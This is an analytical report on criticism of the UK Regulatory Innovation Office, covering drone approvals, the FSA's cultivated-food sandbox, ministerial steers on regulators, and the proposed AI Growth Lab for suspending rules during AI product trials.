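# Criticism of the UK Regulatory Innovation Office: faster approval, regulator independence and safety

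## What the Regulatory Innovation Office does and why it is criticised

The Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) is a small UK government unit that works with regulators and companies to remove regulatory barriers to new technology. The Labour government set it up in October 2024. It cannot permit a drone flight, license a medicine or overrule a regulator such as the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) or the Food Standards Agency (FSA). It can give grants, bring companies and regulators together, and help ministers put pressure on regulators. Critics of the office, and of the wider growth policy it belongs to, fear that this influence is enough to pull regulators away from their main job of protecting the public.

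Lord Willetts, the Conservative minister for universities and science from 2010 to 2014, has chaired the office since March 2025. *Regulatory Innovation Office Chair* (2025), the UK government's notice of his terms of reference, describes him as the "independent chair", although the office is part of a government department. Some of what he took over was older than the office. The Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert committee that advises on how to regulate emerging technologies, dates from 2020, and the Regulators' Pioneer Fund had already run several rounds of grants.

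### Six technologies

The office began with drones, engineering biology, space and AI in healthcare. It added two more areas in January 2026, according to GEN's *Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO)*, a profile by an entrepreneurship network, and by July its list included robotics and defence technology. The office's own annual report and the UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) give an idea of the work:

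- On drones, it works with the CAA and the Department for Transport to speed up approvals, above all for flights beyond the pilot's line of sight.
- Engineering biology is the design of cells and organisms to make products such as foods, medicines and materials. The office spent its first year here mostly on novel foods. By spring 2027 it plans to publish a map of the rules for companies that engineer bacteria as treatments.
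- In space, satellite operators complained of sending the same information to several regulators. The CAA has agreed to explore licensing an operator once instead of licensing each mission.
- AI in healthcare includes software that turns a doctor's conversation with a patient into notes. The office works on this with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).
- On robotics, it is preparing safety guidance with the Health and Safety Executive and clearer online guidance for makers of farm robots.
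- Defence technology means uncrewed vehicles for air, land and water, whose makers may need approval from both civilian and military regulators. The office spoke to more than 100 businesses about this in the first half of 2026.

The barriers vary widely. In *Promoting growth through regulatory reform*, a personal essay and not official policy, Willetts (2026) writes that the office does not assume the problem lies in legislation. Sometimes two public bodies read the same rules differently. In June 2025, NHS England told hospitals and surgeries that note-taking software counted as a medical device even if it only produced summaries, which Willetts says was not quite the MHRA's approach. Other barriers do come from an Act of Parliament. The Highways Act of 1835 bans "carriages" from the pavement, and no court has yet decided whether a delivery robot is one.

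This variety matters for the safety argument. Letting a satellite company fill in one form instead of three does not obviously make anyone less safe, but some of the office's other plans directly concern safety standards. The office will ask the Regulatory Horizons Council to examine how space regulators apply the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Willetts thinks this principle works as a ratchet, because there is always a lower level of risk to aim for, and regulators may give up other gains, such as lower cost, to reach it.

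### Grants, meetings and ministers

The grants are small compared with what regulators spend. In its first annual report, *One Year On*, the Regulatory Innovation Office (2025) lists about £8.9 million for the fourth round of the Pioneer Fund and up to £3.6 million for a fund that helps regulators use AI. Together, the two funds come to roughly 0.2% of the £5.4 billion gross spent in 2023/24 by the 17 regulators that the Prime Minister wrote to about growth in December 2024, and some of the money goes to local councils. Willetts reports that many regulators say they would like to help with new technologies but are too short of staff. Even a small grant may therefore determine which products get a specialist team.

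Some of the money supports regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where firms test a product with a regulator's help, sometimes with particular rules relaxed. The Financial Conduct Authority opened the first British one in 2016. In many sandboxes the law stays as it is and the regulator works out how to apply it. The MHRA's AI Airlock, which the office supports, does this for medical AI, and its first round covered tools that help write radiology reports. The Digital Securities Sandbox is more powerful, because Parliament has allowed financial regulators to switch off some legal requirements during the trial. Willetts would like other regulators to have similar powers, and ministers plan to provide them across the economy through the Regulating for Growth Bill.

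The office's second lever is meetings. It says it worked or "engaged" with more than 150 businesses and more than 40 regulators in its first year. These figures measure contact and do not show that the office solved a problem for each firm. Willetts also thanks four groups that speak for business or technology companies for helping him understand the issues: techUK, the CBI, the Start-Up Coalition and the Bessemer Society.

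Critics also raise the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it regulates rather than the public. Willetts accepts that capture by established companies is "a real risk", but argues that new technologies are disruptive, so getting them to market faster weakens incumbents. This is a fair reply to the worry about incumbents, but it does less to address the worry that start-ups and their investors, who also have an interest in lighter rules, could gain too much influence. Every testimonial in the annual report's chapters on the first four technologies comes from a company or a trade association. This reflects the office's choice of whom to quote and is not evidence that any regulator made a bad decision.

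The third lever, ministers' backing, has drawn the most suspicion. A ministerial steer is a letter or statement in which ministers tell a regulator what priorities to weigh, without deciding individual cases. The office helped with one in April 2025, when the science minister, Lord Vallance, and the aviation minister, Mike Kane, wrote to the CAA about drones. On its *About us* page, the office says it works with ministers to give regulators "political cover" to change their behaviour and "increase risk appetite". Risk appetite is the amount of possible harm that a government or regulator will accept in return for a benefit.

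Willetts defends this on democratic grounds. Regulators may take the blame alone when something they approved goes wrong, but nobody blames them for the benefits lost when a product never appears. His example is falls from height, which killed 50 workers in 2023–24. Drones could do some of the inspections that put workers at risk of falling, but the CAA's expertise is in mid-air collisions, not falls from scaffolding. He thinks elected ministers should weigh the two risks against each other and then stand by the regulator.

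Willetts, the office's chair, rejects the idea of a "super-regulator" above the existing ones, and says the office is not one. But he complains that there is "no real mechanism for overriding" regulators in the wider national interest, and proposes that a group of ministers should be able to send them letters of instruction. The office could bring unresolved cases to that group. He makes this proposal in a personal essay, and the office has no such route today. Still, the concern about independence is easier to understand when the chair himself wants ministers to have more power over regulators.

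### The Growth Duty and the Regulation Action Plan

The Growth Duty in the Deregulation Act 2015 already requires many regulators to have regard to economic growth in their work, though it does not make growth their main purpose. Willetts says the duty has had little effect on the behaviour of many regulators. The government intends to strengthen it in the same bill that would create the new sandbox powers.

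The office is one part of a much larger programme, which UK ministers set out in March 2025 in *New approach to ensure regulators and regulation support growth* (2025), usually known as the Regulation Action Plan. They argued that British regulation had become too complex, too unpredictable and "too risk averse", partly because politicians and regulators both want to avoid criticism when something goes wrong. They cited studies that put the cost of red tape as high as £70 billion a year, while admitting that the government had no robust understanding of the cumulative cost to business. Under the plan, the office deals with particular barriers to innovation and tries to change regulators' "behaviour and attitudes" towards it.

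The main promise was to cut the administrative cost of regulation by 25% before the end of the Parliament, a cut the government later valued at £5.6 billion a year. A company can spend less on administrative tasks, such as filling in forms and reporting, while its duties stay the same, so the target does not in itself require weaker protection. By July 2026 the government had identified £2.6 billion of annual savings, but also £0.6 billion of new burdens. That left about £2 billion net, of which it had delivered roughly £1.5 billion.

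Other parts of the plan affect regulators' independence more directly. Ministers now review each key regulator's performance, with two reviews a year planned, and agree "Growth Goals" that set out how the regulator should support the economy. A public dashboard tracks the results, and the office will use it to monitor its agreements with regulators on novel foods, cosmetics and bacterial treatments. The office did not create this system of reviews and goals, so critics who object to it are objecting to the growth policy. But the office works within the system, and a regulator may find it hard to treat the office's advice as optional when ministers are also judging the regulator's performance.

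### After the abolition of DSIT

The Regulatory Innovation Office belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, and its official page listed it there in April. Prime Minister Andy Burnham then broke up the department, as Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported on 21 July. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), dated the following day, sets out where the main functions went. The Department for Business and Trade became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), with responsibility for emerging sectors and innovative firms, while the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office.

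The fact sheet does not name the Regulatory Innovation Office. The office is probably in DBIST, the obvious successor department, and Willetts is probably still its chair. Sifted's *Lord Willetts*, a speaker page for a technology conference, lists him as chair under that department. But a conference page is weak evidence for the structure of government, and no official confirmation has been found.

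The office's relationship with the Better Regulation Executive is even less clear. The Chancellor, John Healey, restored the executive at the October 2026 Budget, and in November the government named William Sargent as its chair, a post he had held from 2005 to 2009. According to Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026), it is a joint unit of the Treasury and the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, tasked with pushing every department towards the 25% target. That suggests a rough division of labour in which the executive cuts paperwork across the whole economy and the office works on new technologies. But the article does not mention the office, and there is no sign that one body reports to the other. If the office is in DBIST, the two share at least one minister, because the business secretary sits on the group that oversees the executive.

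### Criticism from two directions

Some critics think the office, or the policy around it, achieves too little. Willetts appeared before MPs on 14 July 2026, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The work of Innovate UK and the Regulatory Innovation Office* (2026). MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that lawmakers criticised the office for lacking proper performance metrics and pressed him for evidence of its effect on the economy. The office wrote the only full account of its first year, which GEN describes as a self-assessment and not an independent evaluation. The Public Accounts Committee criticised the wider policy, finding that the Treasury and the business department lacked a "robust plan" for cutting the costs of regulation, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026).

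Others want the office to have more power. Before DSIT's abolition, the think tank Re:State proposed moving it to the Cabinet Office as part of a stronger centre for regulatory reform, according to Civil Service World's *Regulation ‘too often the default response’ to policy problems, report warns*. Kingman and Vadera (2026), in *Taming Leviathan*, call for a new UK Innovation Office with a basis in law, which would absorb existing schemes and oversee trials under modified rules in every sector. These proposals would further worry people who think the present arrangements already go too far.

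Critics make three main charges, often against the growth policy or the planned sandbox powers without naming the office. They say that pressure from ministers to support growth threatens regulators' independence, that companies have too much influence over which rules the government treats as barriers, and that faster approvals and relaxed rules will weaken protections for the public. The Regulatory Innovation Office says it aims to support innovation "while protecting safety and preserving regulatory independence".

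## Steering and funding regulators: drones and cultivated food

The office can steer a regulator by getting ministers to set the regulator's priorities, as with drones, or fund some of its work, as with food grown from animal cells. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee examined both in *Regulators and growth* (2026), an inquiry into what the government expects of regulators under its growth policy. The inquiry covered the whole policy, but the committee devoted a session on 10 February 2026 to questioning Lord Willetts about the office.

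### Drones and falls from height

Willetts told the peers that the CAA is "absolutely focused on safety in airspace". Preventing falls is the job of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which answers to a different department. He therefore repeated his argument that using drones to inspect pylons and tall buildings would be "a net reduction in risk" for the country, even if the CAA saw only the added danger in the air. He made the same case for drones that carry defibrillators to people having heart attacks. Willetts writes in his January essay that Sweden began using them about four years ago and that the UK is only now running trials.

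The logic is sound, because a regulator that counts only one kind of death can make its own field safer and the country more dangerous. But this shows only that drones could lower overall risk. Willetts did not give the numbers needed to tell whether they do, and the numbers he did give conflict. His essay says that falls caused 50 deaths in 2023–24, about a third of all deaths at work, but he told the Lords that there were 40 workplace deaths a year from all causes. He probably meant 40 from falls.

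The benefit depends on how many of those workers died doing something a drone could have done. A drone can photograph a cracked roof tile, but somebody still has to climb up and replace it. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the 50 deaths happened during inspections and that drones replaced half of those climbs. That would save 2.5 lives a year. One helicopter collision every two years, with five people killed each time, would cancel the gain.

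Willetts also said that, as far as he knew, no civilian drone had ever caused a fatal accident in Europe. This is somewhat reassuring, but a record without deaths doesn't rule out a low rate of fatal accidents. If the chance of a fatal accident is *p* per flight, the chance of seeing none in *n* flights is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which only drops to 5% when *p* reaches about 3/*n*. A million flights without a death would therefore still be compatible with a rate of three fatal accidents per million flights. At that rate, ten million flights a year would lead to about 30 fatal accidents. The record was also achieved under the present cautious rules, so it is little guide to how safe drones would be under lighter ones.

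A convincing claim that drones lower overall risk would need counts of flights, crashes, near misses and deaths, and of the dangerous climbs that drones replaced. It would also need a separate calculation for each use, because fewer deaths among roof inspectors would not justify takeaway deliveries over a town.

### When other people bear the risk

Even a correct total doesn't show who gains and who is exposed. The worker who stays on the ground is safer, and the employer may save money on scaffolding. The new risk falls on people in helicopters and light aircraft and on people underneath the drone, who may get nothing from the inspection. Delivery drones also create noise for residents who haven't ordered anything. Hobby pilots could also lose out if existing aircraft face tougher rules, which Willetts writes would make it easier to fit drones into the airspace.

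Willetts himself observes that people tolerate more danger when driving than when flying because they care how much control they have over the outcome. This is a reason not to judge drones simply by adding up deaths, since the people under a drone's route have not chosen to take part.

According to the Industry and Regulators Committee's inquiry report, *Time is money* (2026), Dame Julia Black, a professor of law and regulation at Oxford, asked peers who would bear the risk "if something goes wrong". Her question was about the growth policy in general. For drones, an answer would have to cover insurance, compensation and a say for residents over routes, and these would still need settling even if the national death toll fell.

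Willetts would leave such choices to ministers. He wants their letters to regulators to set clearer priorities and explain the benefits, but said he was "very wary" of simply telling regulators to take more risk. He accepted that regulators must stay within the law and that some changes might need legislation. Ministers can therefore use a letter to remind the CAA of benefits it may already consider, but not to change the duties Parliament gave it.

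Baroness Harding of Winscombe said that ministers often find it convenient to leave responsibility with the regulator. Willetts called this "a very fair challenge" and replied that a letter should offer the public something, often including lower risk, and that drones had made the most progress in public services such as carrying blood samples.

### Food grown from animal cells

Hoxton Farms, a London start-up, takes a small sample of cells from a pig and grows them in tanks like those in a brewery. After a couple of weeks it harvests the fat, which it plans to sell to food manufacturers. British law treats the fat as a novel food. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary debates, companies cannot lawfully sell such products without a safety assessment. The FSA and Food Standards Scotland assess applications and make recommendations to ministers.

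The two agencies opened a sandbox for cell-cultivated products on 10 March 2025, and eight companies joined. In a paper about the launch, the Food Standards Agency acknowledged that the technology poses "specific safety risks" and that many of the companies had never worked with regulators.

Willetts told the Lords that the office was putting about £1.5 million into the sandbox. Annie Conde, chief of staff at Hoxton Farms, told the Industry and Regulators Committee that the figure was £1.6 million over two years. Willetts's essay gives £3 million, but Katie Pettifer, the FSA's chief executive, told the same committee that £3 million also covers a separate research programme on precision fermentation, which uses microbes to make food ingredients. About £1.5 million therefore looks right for the sandbox alone. The money came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which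 the office was part of at the time.

The time saving is less clear. Willetts said that approval takes five years and that the aim is to cut this to two and a half. Pettifer described the same aim, but explained that the starting figure, four and a half to five years, is for approval in the European Union. The FSA had not yet approved any cultivated product for people to eat, so the UK had no approval time of its own to halve. Conde said that novel foods in general usually take more than 30 months to approve in the UK. If she is right, a target of two and a half years would only bring cultivated products level with other novel foods.

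Comparisons with Singapore need similar care. Conde put the average there at about 12 months, but Pettifer said Singapore starts counting at a different point in the process and spends about as long as the FSA on the application itself.

The FSA hopes to save time mainly by telling companies what evidence it wants before they apply. At present, its scientific committees may ask for more data, for example on how a product affects gut bacteria, and the company has to go away and produce it. Asking earlier shortens the process without removing the test. The main safeguards remain:

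- The FSA still assesses each product, and it has published guidance on the allergens that companies must test for.
- According to Conde, the UK wants data from five complete production runs, while the US and Singapore want three.
- Companies in the sandbox get no easier treatment when the FSA assesses their applications. Other companies can use its guidance and its advice service.
- Ministers in England, Wales and Scotland make the final decisions.

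By January 2026, ten months after the launch, the FSA had validated two applications and approved none. Pettifer said the agency was "averse" to risk on food safety and open to risk only in how it works. She said she had heard nothing from the government or food businesses that sounded like pressure to lower standards. As chief executive, she had good reason to tell Parliament this, but the requirement for five production runs supports her account. It was still in place even though Conde had complained that the extra runs delayed her company's application.

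One of the FSA's wider reforms, separate from the office's sandbox, shows that faster procedures can involve a safety judgement. Some products, such as additives in animal feed, used to need a new approval every ten years. The FSA now reopens a case when the evidence changes, and companies must report any new safety evidence. Pettifer conceded that someone could argue a regular check might catch something, but she thought the new process managed the risk.

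All this could soon matter less, because the UK and the EU plan an agreement on food and plant standards. If the UK aligns fully with EU food law, the EU will take over the approvals. The FSA has already paused further reforms to its process while it waits for the outcome.

### What the grant changed

The office's money changed the FSA's priorities. Willetts told the Lords that, according to the FSA, the grant made the agency "less open to legal challenge" from food companies that wanted it to deal with something else first. Pettifer did not mention legal challenges, so that claim rests on Willetts's second-hand account. But she confirmed that ring-fenced money had let the FSA prioritise some businesses and technologies over others, which regulators usually find hard to do. She called the funding "a game-changer", and thought the Growth Duty mattered less to an agency with so little discretion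 in most of its work.

This is the strongest evidence in the food case for the charge about independence. The government created the FSA after the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis, which Pettifer said led to 200 deaths and cost the economy about £7 billion. It had the agency report to the health department, rather than the department that represented the food industry, so that people would trust it more. The grant gives a technology department, which also promotes industry, some say over which products get the FSA's attention, though not over whether a product is safe.

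Priorities still matter when a regulator is short of staff. Conde said that more than 400 applications were waiting in 2024. Baroness Valentine worried that the office was doing "the fun stuff" while nobody sped up the boring work. Pettifer replied that at local councils, which inspect most food businesses, the number of environmental health officers working on food had fallen by 15% in 15 years, and the number of trading standards officers had nearly halved. She feared that standards would eventually slip. The office did not cause this decline, and its grant took no money from the inspectors. But new money was available for products that the FSA had yet to approve for people to eat, while basic inspections were under-resourced.

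The sandbox's funding runs out in February 2027, and Pettifer said she could not justify paying for it indefinitely from the FSA's own budget. A regulator that hopes for another grant has a reason to please its funder. There is no sign that this incentive has affected an assessment.

Pettifer also said that people responded to the launch by asking whether the FSA was letting companies "mark their own homework", was too close to them or was fast-tracking dangerous technologies. She did not say who had asked. The FSA answered that the sandbox speeds up its learning, not its approvals. Among environmental and consumer bodies, WWF-UK, Unchecked UK (a think tank that supports protective regulation) and the Consumer Council for Water gave the Lords inquiry evidence about conflicts between growth and other duties. As the committee reported it, they were concerned about the growth policy, not cultivated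 food.

### Access to the office

With about 25 staff, the office depends on outsiders to identify problems. Willetts named techUK, the Startup Coalition and the CBI's technology committee, and told the Lords, "They feed us; they help us." A group might report that four start-ups have run into the same rule. Venture capital funds also complain directly, sometimes warning that they will invest in Singapore instead.

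He named no consumer, patient or worker group with a similar role and described no regular way for them to be heard, though the office may hear from such groups in ways he did not mention. His essay cites Cancer Research UK's point that patients with very aggressive cancers will accept harsher side effects, so he hears about patients' interests in some form.

Consumer groups, trade unions and environmental charities can raise concerns elsewhere. Citizens Advice gave oral evidence to the Industry and Regulators Committee, and in early 2026 the committee published letters from the TUC, which represents trade unions, and Fidra, an environmental charity. The FSA's board meets in public and takes questions. But speaking to Parliament or the FSA is different from helping to choose which rules the office tries to change. A trade association will report a rule that costs its members money, but has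 little reason to report a missing protection.

Willetts's own account of genetically modified food supports wider access. He blames its failure in Britain partly on not engaging with public concerns and not explaining the benefits, and says regulators can learn from this. An office that works on cultivated meat has good reason to hear from consumers before companies start selling it for people to eat.

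Unequal access makes capture more likely but does not prove it. Proof would be something like a regulator dropping a necessary test because companies asked it to. The nearest example in Willetts's evidence is a start-up that had the CAA's permission to spread slug pellets by drone and thought it also needed clearance from the HSE. The delay could have made it miss the autumn planting season and lose a year's revenue. The office brought everyone together, and the HSE concluded that no further assessment was necessary. According to Willetts, the extra step would only have checked that pellets already known to work still worked. If so, the office removed a pointless delay, but he is the only source for this account. Outsiders could judge such cases better if regulators published their reasons.

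### Baroness Hayter's questions

Baroness Hayter of Kentish Town, who chaired the session, asked Willetts whether less regulation and a greater appetite for risk could harm consumers, passengers, patients, workers or the environment. She had served on the Financial Services Consumer Panel during the 2008 crash and remembered people whose homes were worth less than they had paid. Willetts had earlier praised the head of the Financial Conduct Authority for wanting to make mortgages easier to get, even if a few more borrowers got into difficulty.

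Willetts agreed that mortgages involved a real trade-off and added that financial regulation was outside the office's work. He said that regulation should lower people's overall exposure to risk, and that new technologies often both bring benefits and lower risk. That may be true of many technologies, but it does not fully answer her. In his mortgage example, easier lending could make the country better off overall and still ruin some borrowers.

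Hayter then asked whether ministerial steers could undermine regulators' independence. Willetts thought not. He said that regulators remain bound by the law and make "highly specific decisions" themselves, while ministers may legitimately point to wider benefits. In July 2025 he had similarly told MPs on the Business and Trade Committee that the office could "cajole" regulators (*The role of regulators*, 2025). At the same hearing Justin Madders, then a business minister, said that regulators must be independent, but that the government was still looking for the right balance between independence and faster decisions.

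These answers separate general priorities from individual cases, but some of the office's work falls in between. Willetts said that in meetings with start-ups and regulators, the office asks what a sentence in the rules means and whether the regulator could "interpret it in a slightly different way" to make things easier for the companies. A new interpretation can affect every company in a field, so it may matter more than any single approval. The regulator can refuse, but it does so in front of the companies and when ministers are known to support the office.

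However, John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, told the Lords that the government had not pushed him to change his approach to risk and that it understood the importance of his legal independence.

Baroness Drake said that some of the worst regulatory failures happened because regulators did not see a new risk coming. Willetts replied that the office brings in start-ups to tell regulators about their technology, and that the Regulatory Horizons Council does longer-term thinking, but he admitted that capacity was limited. Start-ups may understand their products better than anyone, but they are not the obvious people to identify the risks those products pose.

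### How much risk ministers want

The committee's report, published on 12 May 2026, found that the government had told regulators to be less risk averse without explaining what this meant. It could mean that consumers and businesses should bear greater risks, or only that regulators should be more open to new ideas. The committee also doubted that ministers, regulators and its own witnesses agreed on what risk was. It was criticising the growth policy rather than the office.

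Blair McDougall, the small business minister, said in evidence that he wanted regulators to "err on the side of the reward". Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, said in his evidence that the policy was not a "blanket move away from any focus on risk", but would "rebalance from risk towards growth". The CAA could not tell from either statement how many extra near misses it should accept in return for fewer falls.

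Regulators were unsure about growth as well as risk. According to the Lords committee, the National Audit Office's January 2026 report *Regulating for growth* found that nearly half of the regulators it surveyed did not know how their sponsoring departments defined growth. The Public Accounts Committee complained that there was no robust plan for cutting regulatory costs, which suggests that the confusion began in Whitehall.

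Several witnesses wanted ministers to make the choice openly. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of health professionals, said regulators should not decide which risks the public should accept for the sake of growth. Dan Corry, who reviewed environmental regulation for the government, thought politicians preferred to avoid being explicit and leave the difficult decisions to regulators.

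The Industry and Regulators Committee recommended guidance that would rank regulators' conflicting objectives and set a clear risk appetite for each regulator. Regulators would then explain how they were following the guidance. This is close to what Willetts wants, and it would give ministers more influence over regulators. But the committee also wanted Parliament to be able to scrutinise how much risk the government was asking people to accept, which would make ministers' influence easier to see and challenge.

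Ministers replied in *Government Response to the Committee's report on Time is Money* (2026), dated 8 July, which Parliament published on 14 July. For drones, following the committee's recommendation would mean ministers telling the CAA how much extra risk in the air they will accept in return for fewer deaths on the ground.

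## Suspending rules to test AI products

The FSA's sandbox for cultivated food did not change the law, and neither does the MHRA's AI Airlock for medical AI, which the Regulatory Innovation Office supports. But the AI Growth Lab, which ministers proposed in October 2025, would let companies use AI products on real customers or patients while ministers changed or suspended some of the usual rules. Critics of this idea mostly object to the Lab, or to the Regulating for Growth Bill that would make it possible, not to the office.

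### The AI Airlock

In the Airlock, the MHRA works with developers to find out which rules apply to a product and what evidence would show that it meets them. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), the call for evidence on the Lab, gives the example of TORTUS, software in the Airlock's second phase that drafts notes for a clinician to check.

Dictation software that only helps with notes faces different requirements from software that influences treatment. If software counts as a medical device, its maker must show that it is acceptably safe and consistently does what it is meant to do. Software that performs more complex tasks goes into a higher risk class and needs more evidence. TORTUS is in the lowest risk class, class I.

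The Airlock is also looking at updates to approved products. Some rules are written for products that stay the same after approval, but developers keep changing AI models. Fully checking every change would be slow, but without any checks an approved product could gradually turn into an untested one.

The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a guide for businesses published on 8 July, calls this kind of scheme an "advisory sandbox". Ministers want the new bill to let the MHRA run sandboxes with stronger legal powers.

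In its July 2026 progress report, the UK government said the Airlock had created a clearer route to market for medical AI "without compromising safety", but gave no figures to support this. A clearer route to market helps manufacturers, but showing that safety was maintained would require data on errors and patients' outcomes. The report also said the Airlock now had funding for several years.

Some of the rules the Airlock interprets may change anyway. In September, Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026) reported on amendments to the government's Health Bill that would support a future licensing regime for medical devices.

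### What guidance cannot fix

The best case for suspending rules comes from radiology. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations protect patients from unnecessary X-rays and CT scans. As DSIT explains, they create three legally accountable roles that only registered health professionals can fill, and whose duties include interpreting scans. Software can't register, so it may flag an abnormality or draft a report but can't work alone, however accurate it becomes. The MHRA couldn't change this by writing clearer guidance.

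Hospitals could learn a good deal without a change in the law by running the software silently alongside radiologists and comparing the results. But DSIT has in mind using the software without anyone double-checking it, and hospitals can't test what happens then unless the rule is lifted.

Willetts makes a similar case, using the Digital Securities Sandbox in finance as his model. DSIT also relies heavily on evidence from finance. Citing the OECD, it says the Financial Conduct Authority's Innovate scheme, which includes the 2016 sandbox, brought products to market 40% faster than standard authorisation. DSIT also expects companies in the Lab to attract 6.6 times more investment than they would without a sandbox.

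Neither figure is strong evidence about the effects of suspending the law. The 40% does not isolate the effect of relaxing a rule, because Innovate offers companies other help besides the sandbox. Investment figures are hard to interpret because regulators choose which companies to admit, and investors might have backed the best of them anyway. DSIT's estimate that the Lab could unlock "billions of pounds" by 2035 comes from its own unpublished analysis. None of these numbers measures harm to customers.

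Industry groups welcomed the sandbox plans in May 2026 but warned that businesses still lacked clarity, according to Figueiredo's *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth, stays quiet on broader regulation* (2026). Others worried about safeguards.

### A triage tool in the Lab

DSIT's call for evidence and the July guide are the two main accounts of how a trial would work. The call for evidence is about the Lab, while the July guide covers sandboxes across the economy, including the Lab.

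| Question | DSIT, October 2025 | UK government, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter? | Start-ups, large companies, global AI developers and public bodies | Companies of any size with a "genuine element of innovation"; each sandbox sets its own criteria |
| Who supervises? | A central government team working with regulators, or a lead regulator | "State oversight", including regulators |
| What can't ministers waive? | Consumer, safety and worker protections, fundamental rights and intellectual property | No list, but a promise to maintain "standards and protections" |
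| Who pays for harm? | Existing rights to redress stay the same | "Clear responsibilities", set out in advance |
| When does a trial stop? | At the end of a fixed period, or whenever the Lab decides | At the end of a fixed period, or earlier if risks emerge |
| How does a change become permanent? | Possibly through secondary legislation | Ministers put legislation before Parliament |

In a hypothetical case, a company has built software that questions patients who contact an urgent-care service and decides who needs an ambulance, who needs an appointment and who can stay at home. A regulation requires a clinician to check every decision, and the company says these checks make the software pointless.

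Under DSIT's suggested design, an Act of Parliament would let ministers create each sandbox through secondary legislation, which is law that ministers make under powers in an Act, with less parliamentary scrutiny than an Act receives. They might suspend the clinician's check for a year. The company would apply to take part only after ministers had made that change.

If the company got in, it would receive a licence with its own conditions. These might limit the trial to adults, require anyone with chest pain to be sent straight to a clinician, and require a nurse to review one in ten of the patients the software told to stay at home. Rules that ministers had not changed, including those on medical devices, would still apply.

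DSIT did not decide who should be in charge. It thought a central team would be better at anticipating new uses of AI, partly because the team could draw on the AI Security Institute's knowledge, while a lead regulator would suit heavily regulated sectors. A lead regulator looks like the better choice for triage, because the MHRA knows medical devices and a central team set up to promote AI would have an interest in its own trials succeeding.

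The supervisor could stop the trial at any time, but neither account gives a threshold of harm for doing so. That threshold is hard to set. Suppose clinicians miss two emergencies in every 1,000 patients and the software misses three. In a trial with 10,000 patients in each group, the clinicians would miss about 20 and the software about 30. The standard deviation of the difference is about √(20 + 30), or 7, so a gap of ten could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 patients in each group, the gap would be about 100 and the standard deviation about 22, which would be hard to attribute to chance. A small trial could therefore pass software that misses 50% more emergencies than clinicians do.

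If the software told a man to stay at home and he then had a heart attack, DSIT says his rights under consumer law, contract and tort (which covers negligence) would be unaffected. He could still sue, but his case might be harder to win. Normally he could argue that the law was broken because no clinician had checked the decision, but that requirement would be suspended during the product trial. Neither account mentions compulsory insurance or a compensation fund, either of which would help him more than an unchanged right to go to court.

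If the trial went well, ministers could make the change permanent for urgent-care services nationwide. This may be the riskiest step. The company's licence required the nurse's reviews and the exclusion of chest pain, so a permanent change would need to include them. Otherwise, other companies could use weaker software without the conditions that had made the trial safe. Ministers would also be under pressure to make the change permanent, since the service would have to bring back its clinicians if the old rule returned. DSIT wants to spare companies such "regulatory cliff-edges".

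### Red lines

DSIT said that legislation would specify "red lines", meaning rules that no trial could ever change. Its intended list includes "safety provisions", but the examples in its consultation question on red lines do not. The term "safety provisions" also needs a definition. The radiation regulations exist to protect patients, and under DSIT's radiology proposal the Lab would test what happens without one of their requirements. That trial can't go ahead if every safety rule is a red line, so Parliament needs to know whether only some are, and which ones.

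Which? (2025), a consumer organisation, supports the idea of a sandbox that covers several sectors. In its response to DSIT, it pointed to Open Banking as a measure with a narrow purpose that had led to much wider innovation. But it asked for more protection than DSIT had offered:

- It wanted data protection, privacy and protection from discrimination on the list of red lines. DSIT's "fundamental rights" might cover some of this, but DSIT did not say so.
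- A company might get some assurance that regulators won't pursue it, but it should remain liable to third parties. DSIT's promise on redress meets most of this point.
- Complaints should not become harder because a product crosses sectors. Leaving each sector's complaints system as it is, as DSIT proposes, does not solve this. Sectors also define vulnerable consumers differently, so someone might get extra help from one regulator and none from another.
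- The Lab should look for missing protections as well as unnecessary rules. DSIT wrote almost entirely about rules that hinder AI.
- Each trial should end with a public report, followed by an evaluation. The July guide promises to communicate findings and share lessons "transparently", which is less specific.

A good average result could hide discrimination in the triage example. The software might be excellent for most patients but miss more emergencies among people who speak little English. Which? wanted supervisors to check how harm was distributed, and to count lost time and distress as harm, as well as lost money and injury.

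DSIT's list also included workers' protections, but the July guide names no protected rights. A general promise to maintain protections would give a warehouse worker little to rely on if a trial changed the rules on robots. The guide is a short pamphlet for businesses, so ministers may still intend to keep DSIT's list.

The consultation gives modest support to the charge that business has too much influence. When DSIT asked whether the Lab would make AI easier to develop or adopt, respondents could choose "much easier", "somewhat easier", no effect or "don't know", but not "harder". However, DSIT also invited responses from anyone the Lab would affect, asked about its disadvantages and planned meetings with the public.

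### Making a temporary change permanent

DSIT asked whether a successful trial would justify a faster way to permanently change the law. Which? answered "No", without giving a reason. It also wanted parliamentary scrutiny of any rule changes within the Lab and a statutory oversight committee that included independent experts.

The constitutional worry is about a Henry VIII power, which lets ministers amend an Act of Parliament through secondary legislation. MPs and peers can normally accept or reject such legislation but not amend it. In the triage case, they could not restore the nurse's reviews while accepting the rest of the change.

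Some people want ministers to have the power to make changes permanent. Carr (2026), who spent three years developing proposals for a broader bill on regulators, writes in *The Regulating For Growth Bill* that he thinks this sounds like an enormous Henry VIII power, and he hopes it is. Slow legislation may leave patients waiting years for a product that a trial has already shown to be safe.

DSIT promised "appropriate parliamentary scrutiny" but did not define it. A stronger safeguard would be to give Parliament the full results of a trial, including its failures, before any vote, and to make the change expire unless Parliament renewed it.

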